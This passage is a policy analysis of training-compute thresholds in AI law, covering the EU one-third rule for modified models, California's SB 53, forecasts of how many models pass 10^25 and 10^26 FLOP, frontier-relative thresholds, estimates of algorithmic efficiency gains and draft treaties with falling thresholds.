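Chen and colleagues conclude that their models are well below 10^25 FLOP. Their totals leave out the compute used to train the original Qwen models, which a cumulative count should include. The conclusion probably still holds, because the larger original model, with 17 billion active parameters, would have needed more than 90 trillion training tokens to push the combined total over the threshold.

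A more serious weakness is that the one-third rule becomes more permissive as the original model gets larger. A firm that trains a new model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has the EU's heaviest duties, but a firm that uses the same amount to modify a 10^26 FLOP model normally doesn't become the provider, because it is under the one-third mark of 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The original developer keeps its duties but may know little about what the other firm has done.

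The rule is only an indication of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes building on the rule to cover changes in how a whole AI system behaves, which would help with small modifications that have large effects. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) identifies a more basic gap in that the Commission never clearly defines a model, so it is uncertain when a modified model is a new one.

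California's SB 53 gives less detail. Its compute total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material modification by the developer. The definition does not mention synthetic data, distillation or a margin of error, and the statute has no one-third rule. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute. A firm that uses much less than that to modify another company's model would apparently fall outside the law, however much it changed the model.

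The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered frontier models and also models distilled from them, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. This rule covered distilled models without dividing up the teacher model's compute. Lawmakers later revised the Act to bring it closer to California's law.

### Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

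In 2024, Heim and Koessler judged the compute for fine-tuning negligible compared with pre-training, which was correct for the models of that time. Erben and colleagues later estimated that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of its pre-training compute, so leaving this out of the total would have made no practical difference.

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, showed that this could change. Its developer used reinforcement learning to train an existing model to reason at length before answering. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training (everything after the main run) took about 20% of the total compute. They say they would probably not have predicted such a shift a year earlier. This is one estimate for one model, and most frontier developers do not publish the breakdown, so nobody outside those companies knows how typical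 it is.

A fifth of the total is no longer negligible, but it is still smaller than the average gap between the two measurement methods. The gain in ability from the extra compute matters more. Erben and colleagues think the improvement in reasoning was disproportionately large, although they say that one example may not be representative. The extra compute also equals a quarter of the pre-training compute, so an outside firm that did the same to another company's model would have stayed under Europe's one-third mark, despite turning an ordinary language model into a reasoning model.

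In a more recent example, Thomson, Chen and colleagues report about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP of additional training for the smaller of two models. Reinforcement learning, including the judge models that scored the answers, used about 48% of this. The total excludes the original pre-training, so the 48% can't be compared directly with DeepSeek's 20%. The larger model's average score on the team's tests rose from 73.0 to 78.5, and the final run cost less than $450,000 in chip time.

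The team ran these tests itself and wrote many of them. The gains were uneven, and the coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. The results are fairly good evidence that a modest amount of compute can improve a strong open model in chosen fields, but much weaker evidence that the same amount would produce a better model overall. They provide little evidence about dangerous abilities, which the team was not trying to improve.

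Reinforcement learning compute is also harder to estimate in advance. In the first such stage of the smaller Thomson model, utilisation averaged 35%, with a spread of 16.5 percentage points either way. This spread is nearly half the average, which exceeds the Commission's 30% margin. For the larger model, using the utilisation measured in each stage gave a total 2.2 times as high as assuming 30% throughout. A developer with good logs can correct for this after the run, but that is too late if it has to notify the regulator beforehand.

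The training total excludes the compute used to run a model after training. A reasoning model can use more of this compute by working on a question for longer, or by trying many answers and choosing among them. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which the company demonstrated using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code do not address this compute. California's definition also refers only to training.

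The omission of inference compute is understandable because a developer can report a training total when it releases a model, but can't know how much compute each customer will later use on a question. Under a threshold that combined the two, the same model would be regulated in one use and exempt in another. Erben and colleagues exclude inference compute because they see it as a choice that people make after the developer has finished. That argument is less convincing when the developer runs the model itself and sells longer reasoning as a product. Erben and colleagues agree that the compute counts if the developer uses long reasoning to produce training signals.

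### What a lower number would repair

Lowering the threshold compensates for changes that affect most models in roughly the same way. If better post-training lets developers match an older model with half the compute, halving the threshold restores the original coverage. Lowering it can also compensate for measurement error. A regulator worried that true totals may be 40% higher than the estimates can divide the threshold by 1.4 and accept a few extra notifications.

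Counting training compute works badly when models with equal totals differ widely in ability. Suppose extra computation at the time of use can make some models as capable as others trained with 100 times the compute. To catch them all, the European threshold would have to fall from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission begins to treat a model as general-purpose. It would then cover many ordinary models without identifying which ones people were running with the extra computation. A threshold that rises with the frontier has the same problem at a higher level of compute. Distillation causes a similar problem, since a lower threshold catches more student models but doesn't identify which of them had an exceptional teacher.

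Better drafting can solve some of the remaining problems. Legislators can specify that reinforcement learning counts, including the answers the model generates during it, and can set a separate threshold for modifications. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, one of which, by Scher, would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Both Thomson models would exceed the post-training limit. A prohibition at that level would be drastic, but mandatory notification at a similar level would alert regulators to substantial modifications that the one-third rule misses.

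A compute threshold also needs a rule for when to stop counting. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses continual learning, in which a model's parameters keep changing while people use it. Most language models don't work this way yet, partly because new training tends to damage old skills. If developers solve that problem, a model could be below the threshold at release and above it months later. The European recital refers to activities before deployment and doesn't clearly call for counting to continue afterward.

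## How many models and developers a static or rising threshold catches

The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, is that about 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306) and about 81 will have passed 10^26 (45 to 148). The paper also forecasts that the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date will stay at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, with an interval of 6 to 35.

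### How the forecast works

Kumar and Manning start with the total compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 30 to 40 percent of it to training models that developers release, and the rest to other work such as experiments and running finished models. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, with most going to the biggest. They also have to assume what share goes to the single largest run, because that determines where the frontier is. To estimate the number of models in each size band, they divide the band's compute by the compute of a typical model in it.

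For example, suppose developers use a total of 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year to train models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and the average model in that band takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP. They would train 15 models in that band. Suppose they also use ten times as much compute on models between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. The average model in this higher band takes ten times as much compute too, so they would again train 15 models.

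If every tenfold band has about 15 models, the number of new models above a threshold each year is roughly

$$N = 15 \times \log_{10}(F/T),$$

where $F$ is the largest training run and $T$ the threshold. A static threshold falls further behind $F$ every year. At 4.1-fold growth, the gap widens by about 0.61 of a tenfold step, so each year brings about nine more new models than the year before. With a frontier-relative threshold, $F/T$ never changes, and neither does the number of new models.

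The table applies this formula to a frontier that stood at exactly 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2025.

| Year | Largest run at midyear | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 2026 | 8.3 × 10^26 | 29 | 14 | 15 |
| 2027 | 3.4 × 10^27 | 38 | 23 | 15 |
| 2028 | 1.4 × 10^28 | 47 | 32 | 15 |
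| Total | | 134 | 74 | 60 |

The total for 10^25 also includes models released before 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, lists 21 of them, which brings the total to 155. Kumar and Manning's medians are 165 and 81, so the simple formula comes within 10% of both. This shows that most of the forecast follows from the number of models in each band, the frontier's growth rate and its starting point. It isn't independent confirmation, though, because the 15 comes from their paper.

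The counts depend a good deal on the frontier's starting level. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If the frontier was already at that level at the start of 2025, the formula gives 194 models above 10^25 and 113 above 10^26, both still within the paper's intervals. The share of compute that goes to released models matters much less. A fall from 40% to 30% would lower the frontier by a quarter and reduce the count by about two models a year.

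The growth rate may be too high. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training compute grew at that rate too, the formula would give 129 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 instead of 155, and 48 above 10^26 instead of 74. Chip sales are an imperfect guide to training, because companies can move chips between training and serving users. Even at the slower rate, there would be about six times as many models above 10^25 at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2024.

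The figure of 15 depends on how concentrated training compute is. If models are spread evenly across the bands on a logarithmic scale, 15 models per band means that the largest run uses about 15% of the year's total training compute. If the largest run used 38%, there would be only about six models per band, and if it used 6.6%, there would be 35. Six and 35 are the two ends of Kumar and Manning's interval.

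Raising the European threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would reduce the number of new models it catches by about 15 a year. According to the formula, at 4.1-fold annual growth, the yearly number would return to its old level in about 20 months.

### Epoch's higher projection

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. A model is notable if, for example, it set a record on a recognised test, was cited many times or had very many users.

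Epoch estimates the compute of each year's largest training run from the cost of the cluster, the computing speed per dollar of hardware and the length of the run. It then assumes that the year's other models are distributed in size relative to the largest roughly as they were in 2010–2024. The median case continues past trends, including 4.6-fold annual growth in the compute of the largest run. In the conservative case, spending levels off once companies have finished the clusters already under construction. In the aggressive case, investors fund far larger clusters because they expect AI to automate much of the economy.

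| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models above a tenth of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| All models above 10^26 by 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| All models above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The aggressive case is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast. Epoch calls it plausible but unlikely. Training all the models in it would take around 700 gigawatts of power in 2030, while projections for all AI data centres that year centre on about 100 gigawatts.

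The median case assumes that the number of notable models with known training compute will grow 18% a year, but that number has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch reasonably thinks most of the fall comes from late reporting and from developers publishing less, though it can't rule out a real decline. Linear growth also fits the data since 2010 slightly better than exponential growth does, and Epoch uses the linear fit in its conservative case.

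Epoch tested its method by using older data to project how many new models would exceed each of four high thresholds in 2024. The projections were off by five models on average with data up to 2022, and by 8.5 with data only up to 2019. That is a respectable result for a period that included the arrival of large language models, but an error of five matters a lot when a regulator expects ten models. The test also provides little evidence about the method's accuracy for totals in the hundreds.

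For the end of 2028, Epoch's median is roughly 140 models above 10^26, well above Kumar and Manning's 81 but within their interval. Epoch's figure is higher because its projected frontier starts higher and grows faster. Epoch also expects more models in the bands well below the frontier than in the top one. Of the 162 notable models in its median case for 2030, only 11 are within a factor of ten of the largest run. If that is right, the assumption of 15 models in every band becomes too low as a static threshold falls further behind the frontier.

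The two forecasts are much closer for the top band. In Epoch's median case, total training compute is about five times that of the largest run. If that compute were spread evenly across the bands, 11 or 12 models would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run, which is almost exactly Epoch's own figure.

### Models that a law would count differently

Epoch counts only notable models. This makes little difference near the frontier, where almost every model attracts attention, but Epoch says the true number could be four times its projection for thresholds two or three orders of magnitude below the largest run. In the table above, 10^25 FLOP is more than three orders of magnitude below the frontier by mid-2028, so a regulator using Epoch's method to plan staffing for that threshold could seriously underestimate the number of models it covers.

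The total also depends on whether a law counts variants separately. Epoch's projection counts DeepSeek-R1 and the model it was built on, DeepSeek-V3, as one model. Counting every released variant could make the total several times higher. The one-third rule for modified models keeps the European number down, at least for changes made by other firms. Pinsent Masons reported that in 2025 the EU's AI Office assumed no existing modification was large enough to make the firm behind it a provider of a model with systemic risk.

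Epoch doesn't always apply its own rule. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP counts OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately, although Epoch thinks both probably build on an existing frontier model. These two entries barely affect the total now, but the choice will affect later counts more because reasoning models have become common.

A worldwide count can also overstate how many models a particular law covers. The EU's duties apply to models on the EU market, so a Chinese model available only in China would add to Epoch's total but not to the European Commission's work. But outside lists omit very large models that companies train and use only internally. California's law can still cover those companies because it depends on training rather than sale.

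### What the counts show so far

Epoch's list names 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, the newest from mid-2025. Twelve date from 2025, including Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. The formula would have predicted about nine for the first half of that year. Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

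Epoch thinks another 22 models are below 10^25 but can't confidently rule them out. If all of them were above it, the total would rise from 33 to 55, so even the mid-2025 count is uncertain by more than half.

The main reason is that most developers don't disclose training compute. Erben and colleagues found that, of the companies making reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods and how it divided its compute. Epoch classes only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. It classes ten others as speculative and gives no number for eight of those. Epoch includes Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, because the model performs at least as well as an earlier one above the threshold and Google has plenty of chips.

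For many language models, Epoch estimates compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating compute to score using models with known compute, then reads off the compute that matches another model's score. Its estimate is the median across all the tests. When Epoch checked the method on models with known compute, leaving each one out of the fitting in turn, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

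An error of that size can easily put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold, but the estimate from its test scores was 1.5 × 10^25. Eleven of the 33 models on the list have estimates less than 2.2 times the threshold. The method also becomes less reliable as efficiency improves, so Epoch didn't use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Epoch also leaves out reasoning models because the extra computation they use when answering distorts the comparison.

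On the assumptions in the first table, about 62 models would have passed 10^25 by early October 2026 and about 14 would have passed 10^26. Epoch's median implies around 25 above 10^26. These are projections, and no public tally is complete enough to show which is closer. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months. The formula gives between two and three a month for 2026, so reaching "tens" would take most of a year.

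The AI Act's transparency duties provide another rough check. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, found 39 summaries and judged that about 20 more were missing. That makes about 59 models, not counting older ones whose providers have until 2027. The duty also covers models far below 10^25, so only some of the 59 would have the heavier obligations. The formula gives about 25 new models above 10^25 worldwide between August 2025 and August 2026, which is compatible with the count of 59, but so are many other estimates.

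The European Commission is in a better position to count, since providers must notify it. It says most of the relevant providers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for complying with the Act, but it doesn't say how many relevant providers there are. Even an annual total, without names or exact figures, would let outsiders test the forecasts.

### From models to developers

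The 33 models on Epoch's list come from 12 developers.

| Country | Developers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Inflection, Nvidia | 26 |
| China | Zhipu, ByteDance, Huawei | 4 |
| France | Mistral | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco | 1 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the models. American organisations developed nearly four fifths of the models above 10^25 FLOP. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found that they had developed just over half of the confirmed models above 10^23 FLOP, or 43 of 81. There may be more Chinese developers than the table shows, because secrecy and language make their models harder to find. Above 10^26 FLOP, Epoch lists one model from xAI and one from Anthropic.

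The number of developers matters because some duties fall on a company once, however many models it releases. A developer can write one safety framework for all its models, and a regulator can discuss it with the same people each time. Each new model still needs its own testing, since it may have abilities the previous one lacked.

A total of 165 models seems more likely to come from about 23 developers than from 60, because much of the growth consists of the same companies releasing more models. The higher figure assumes that the average stays at just under three models per developer, but repeat releases should raise it. Of the 12 models from 2025 on Epoch's list, 11 came from companies that already had one there, and only Huawei was new. At one new developer for every 12 models, there would be about 23 developers by the time there were 165 models. That rate is based on only half a year,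 though, and cheaper computing could bring in newcomers faster.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice assumed that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the 10^25 FLOP threshold might soon cover many models that were not among the most advanced, and cited estimates of hundreds of models within a few years. Twelve developers would fall within the range of 5 to 15, even before excluding those that don't sell in Europe, but twenty-three would do so only if about a third stayed out of the European market.

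### Thresholds that rise with the frontier

A frontier-relative threshold, which Kumar and Manning call "frontier-connected", would keep the annual number of new models it covers close to what those experts planned for. The experts also supported expanding the European AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. In 2028, that would be about two people for each of the 47 new models in the table under a static threshold of 10^25, or nearly seven per model under a threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run.

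That advantage depends on training staying as concentrated as Kumar and Manning expect. Epoch finds that historically a median of only three notable models a year were above a tenth of the largest run, but in its aggressive case there are 56 in 2030. Under the same rule, a regulator's workload would be small if one or two companies outspent everyone else and large if dozens kept up.

Ranking models by training compute would give more control over how many are covered. Epoch AI's database classes a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. On the assumptions in the first table, the ten largest models to date would each have used at least about an eighth as much compute as the largest, and about 14 new models a year would qualify. If many more companies reached the frontier at once, the cutoff would rise, preventing much of the extra regulatory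 work. But a model could then fall outside the top ten just because others were slightly larger.

The frontier can also be defined by time. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 proposal for independent audits of the leading companies, uses a 12-month threshold but acknowledges problems with time-based thresholds. In compute terms, a one-year lag would cover models larger than the biggest training run of a year earlier. At 4.1-fold annual growth, that threshold is about a quarter of the current largest run, and about nine new models a year would exceed it. *Frontier AI Auditing* also notes that reinforcement learning and inference compute are growing in importance, so the model with the biggest training run may not be the most capable.

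All these designs limit the regulator's workload by exempting models that would once have qualified. In mid-2028, a threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run would be 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. It would exempt 17 of that year's 32 new models above 10^26 FLOP, California's current threshold. These exemptions would suit a regulator watching for new abilities, but not one trying to cover every model above a fixed level of danger.

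Lawmakers would also have to decide whether models that are already covered stay covered as the threshold rises. If a model's status changed with the frontier, about 12 models would be covered at any time. Even the largest model in the world would stop being covered about 20 months later, when a training run ten times its size appeared. If a model's status were fixed at release, the regulator would have 60 models to supervise after four years, and the developer of an old model would keep its duties while a competitor released an equally large model without any.

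Developers would find it hard to know whether they were covered. Before Grok-3, the largest training run for which Epoch has a figure was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold at one tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 alone would have raised the threshold ninefold, to 4.6 × 10^25. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same month. Epoch's central estimate for that model is 3.4 × 10^25, which is well above the old threshold and below the new one. But Epoch's range runs from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26, so outsiders couldn't have known whether the new threshold covered it.

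Anthropic would have known its own total but not necessarily xAI's. If the largest run is secret, its developer has information that determines everyone else's legal duties, and could choose whether to free its competitors from regulation by announcing the run. Outside estimates can't reliably show who is covered, since those that Epoch labels "Speculative" may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction, which is more than the factor of ten on which the threshold depends.

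A regulator could solve much of this by collecting the figures in confidence and publishing one threshold for the whole year. Suppose it set the threshold each January at one tenth of the largest run so far. Developers would know whether a run planned for that year was covered, but the largest run would keep growing, and by December the threshold would be only about 1/41 of it. On the same assumptions, the threshold would cover about 20 new models a year instead of 15. Covering five extra models seems reasonable if it lets developers know the threshold before they start training. The regulator would still need a rule for which year's threshold applies to a run that continues into the next January.

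## Calculating how fast a ratcheting threshold must fall

A ratcheting threshold that starts at $T_0$ should fall to $T_0/g^t$ after $t$ years, where $g$ is the yearly efficiency gain. Nobody knows $g$ with any precision, so the table applies five published estimates to a threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP.

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After five years | Time to fall tenfold |
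|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 25 months |
| 6x | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 15 months |
| 10x | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^20 | 12 months |
| 16x | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 9.5 × 10^18 | 10 months |
| 60x | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 7 months |

The last two rows are not forecasts, because the estimates of 16x and 60x describe only about two years of progress. They may be right for that period, but that doesn't mean developers can keep up the same pace for five years. After five years at 60x, the threshold would equal the compute a single Nvidia H100 performs in about half a minute. By the parameter method, that is enough to train a model of ten million parameters on about 200 million tokens, and a model that small could store only a tiny fraction of the knowledge in a 10^25 FLOP model.

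Any error in $g$ also compounds over time. A regulator who assumed 3x when the true rate was 6x would have a threshold 32 times too high after five years. One who assumed 16x when the true rate was 3x would have a threshold about 4,300 times too low.

### Where the estimates come from

The best-known estimate is 3x a year. It comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who studied models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law that predicts a model's loss from its parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$, and assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token worth more every year:

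$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{b(Y-Y_0)}.$$

Here $Y$ is the year, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $a$ and $b$ are rates estimated from the data. Since training compute is about $6ND$, the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of $g = e^{a+b}$ a year. If $g$ is 3, this compute halves about every eight months.

This estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out gains from teaching models to reason. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate as much as nine times too high. A recalculation with newer data kept the central figure of 3x but gave a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x.

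*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also from Epoch AI, measures ability by test results instead of loss. It combines many tests into one capability score $S$ and relates this to training compute $C$:

$$S = k \log C + q,$$

where $q$ is the quality of the developer's methods. The value of $k$ comes from families of models that a developer trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. Dividing the yearly rise in $q$ by $k$ gives $\log g$. The results ranged from 1x to 50x a year, and the models with the best methods at each time gave about 9x. Epoch's later summary gives a central estimate of 6x.

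The range is so wide largely because $k$ is hard to estimate. The estimate is based on just 12 of Meta's Llama models, and small errors in it change the calculated gain a lot. If the true $k$ were half the estimate, a gain of 6x would become at least 36x.

The two highest rates in the table come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that advocates an international halt to superintelligence development. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests, MIRI picked out every model that reached the score with less compute than any earlier one, then fitted a line through those models. The median line shows required compute falling 16x a year. A weighted average that favors the lines MIRI considers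 more informative gives 57x, which MIRI rounds to 60x.

The estimated rate varies widely by score. Required compute fell 8.6-fold a year at a score of 20, 210-fold at 25 and about 30,000-fold at 45. The trend line for 45 starts with Grok-3, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute. That drop reflects how much compute xAI used to get there first, rather than a tenfold improvement made in a week. When a critic raised this problem, MIRI reran the analysis without Grok-3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The weighted average fell to 44x a year and the median stayed at 16x. MIRI's overall guess is that the compute needed to catch up falls 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

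MIRI also compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it with about a tenth of the training compute, which works out to a reduction in training compute of about 40x a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers and costs more to run, despite being smaller, so some of the saving in training is lost each time someone uses the model. The base models, before this reasoning training, scored about the same, which is better evidence that training itself had become more efficient.

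A single dataset can produce nearly the whole range of estimates. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Improvements shared across the field made training 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last parts of that period, or about 3.5x a year. Among major developers, the least compute used to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold in about two years, or roughly 6x a year. With smaller developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, or roughly 60x a year. The 3.5x figure describes a typical developer's progress, while the 60x figure reflects the most compute-efficient models from any developer.

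Publications from 2026 still give widely different estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2x to 6x, but takes this from a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, cites estimates from 3x to 60x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about 4x by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Epoch AI newsletter's author now guesses 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, and says the answer might change from day to day.

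### Whether the gains shrink at smaller scales

The formula uses the same $g$ at every level of compute, but some improvements save a larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing improvements from a small language model and measuring how much extra compute it then needed. Together, the tested improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, an older type of model, while multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7 times.

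They then trained models of different sizes to compare the LSTM with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, they estimated a total gain of 3,360x over the LSTM from all the improvements. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from switching to the Transformer and better balancing parameters and data. Both changes help more at larger scales.

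If future improvements work the same way, the threshold will need to fall more slowly as it gets lower. Suppose a year's new methods cut the compute needed for a 10^25 FLOP model by a factor of three, and this factor shrinks by about a fifth for every tenfold drop in compute. After five years, the threshold should then be 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, instead of the 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP that a constant factor would give. If the factor starts at 16 and shrinks in the same way, the threshold should be 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, more than ten times the value in the table.

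This is only suggestive, because the largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and the estimates for 2023 extrapolate over about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of better training data, which may matter more. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If training efficiency had grown 10x a year, it would have risen about a million times in between, and the two designs aren't different enough to explain a gain that large. Epoch AI attributes much of the gap to data, which developers now filter heavily, buy from specialists and generate with other models.

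Mertens and colleagues also found very large compute savings in small models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that efficiency gains mostly benefit large ones. Both findings can be true if new designs help most at large scale while better data and distillation greatly help small models.

All of these estimates come from years in which developers also greatly increased their use of compute. If larger runs were partly responsible for the measured gains, a law that stopped runs from growing would also lower $g$. AI systems that do AI research could raise it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this feedback with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers. If AI systems are taking over research tasks fast enough, progress accelerates when doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency, and slows when it less than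 doubles efficiency. The paper's central estimate for this return is 1.07, where 1 means an exact doubling, but the 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 covers both outcomes. A constant $g$ is therefore a convenient assumption, but it should not be written into law for decades.

### Which rate a regulator needs

A threshold meant to cover a fixed level of ability should fall at the catch-up rate, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a known model falls. A rate for the average developer would be too low, because the first developer to build a dangerous model below the threshold might be much more efficient than average. But the most extreme catch-up figures are also unreliable, since they may reflect a single wasteful early model or a single later model trained specifically for the test.

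The rate also depends on the task and the level of ability measured. The compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, fell 44-fold over seven years, but Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* warns that this figure depends on the target. With an easier target, more of the progress would appear to come from extra compute, and with a harder one, almost all of it would appear to come from better methods. Mertens and colleagues found shared gains of 7.5x on MMLU-Pro but 11x on difficult mathematics problems over the same period. A regulator worried about help with biological weapons should therefore measure the rate on tasks relevant to that danger.

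Better data belongs in $g$, because a model that learned a dangerous skill from well-chosen data is as dangerous as one that learned it from a larger amount of bad data. $g$ should not include gains from training on material that closely resembles the tests, because such training raises scores without adding much real ability. Outsiders often can't tell the two apart, which is a reason to use private tests or tests that change regularly.

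Distillation belongs in $g$ only if the law leaves the teacher's training out of the compute total. DistilBERT, an early distilled model mentioned by Epoch AI, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Under a rule like the EU's, which doesn't count the teacher's training, this looks like a 33-fold gain in efficiency, and the threshold has to fall to catch the student. If a law counted the teacher's compute in full, the total would no longer reflect that gain, and lowering the threshold would correct for distillation twice. The regulator therefore needs an estimate of $g$ that counts compute the same way the law does.

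The gain from distillation also depends on whether developers have access to a suitable teacher. Anyone can use the strongest models as teachers if they are open, but catching up will take longer if their owners restrict access and can enforce the restriction. A regulator therefore can't assume that a rate measured while strong open models were appearing every few months will still hold if those releases stop.

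Even if $g$ were exactly right, many models would still fall on the wrong side of the threshold. Mertens and colleagues found that, among models released by the same developer at about the same time, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. That gap is larger than a year's progress under most of the estimates above.

### Proposals for a falling threshold

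In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called in *Time* magazine for a limit on the compute anyone could use to train an AI system. He wanted the limit to fall over time to compensate for more efficient algorithms, but didn't specify where it should start or how fast it should fall.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) gives compute thresholds but not the rate at which they should fall. The draft treaty bans AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and requires safeguards for those above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so nobody could have kept using GPT-4.

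The treaty's summary says that both thresholds will need to fall, but its article on threshold revisions doesn't oblige member states to lower the Moratorium Threshold. The article recognises that dangerous systems will require less compute over time, but it only has the states meet at least once a year to review the threshold. A later article lets a new international agency adjust both thresholds, and even lift the moratorium if there is compelling evidence that people can build superhuman AI safely.

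*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's more detailed draft, sets three limits.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval in advance, uses only approved methods, and is open to monitoring |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited, including for models that existed before the agreement |

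Unlike Miotti's treaty, this draft lets people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025 and noted that the weights of many were already public. Governments couldn't realistically take back those weights, but they might be able to stop anyone from improving the models much. The draft has no formula for lowering its thresholds either, but an international technical body may change them, subject to a veto by the United States or China.

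### MIRI's reasons for its numbers

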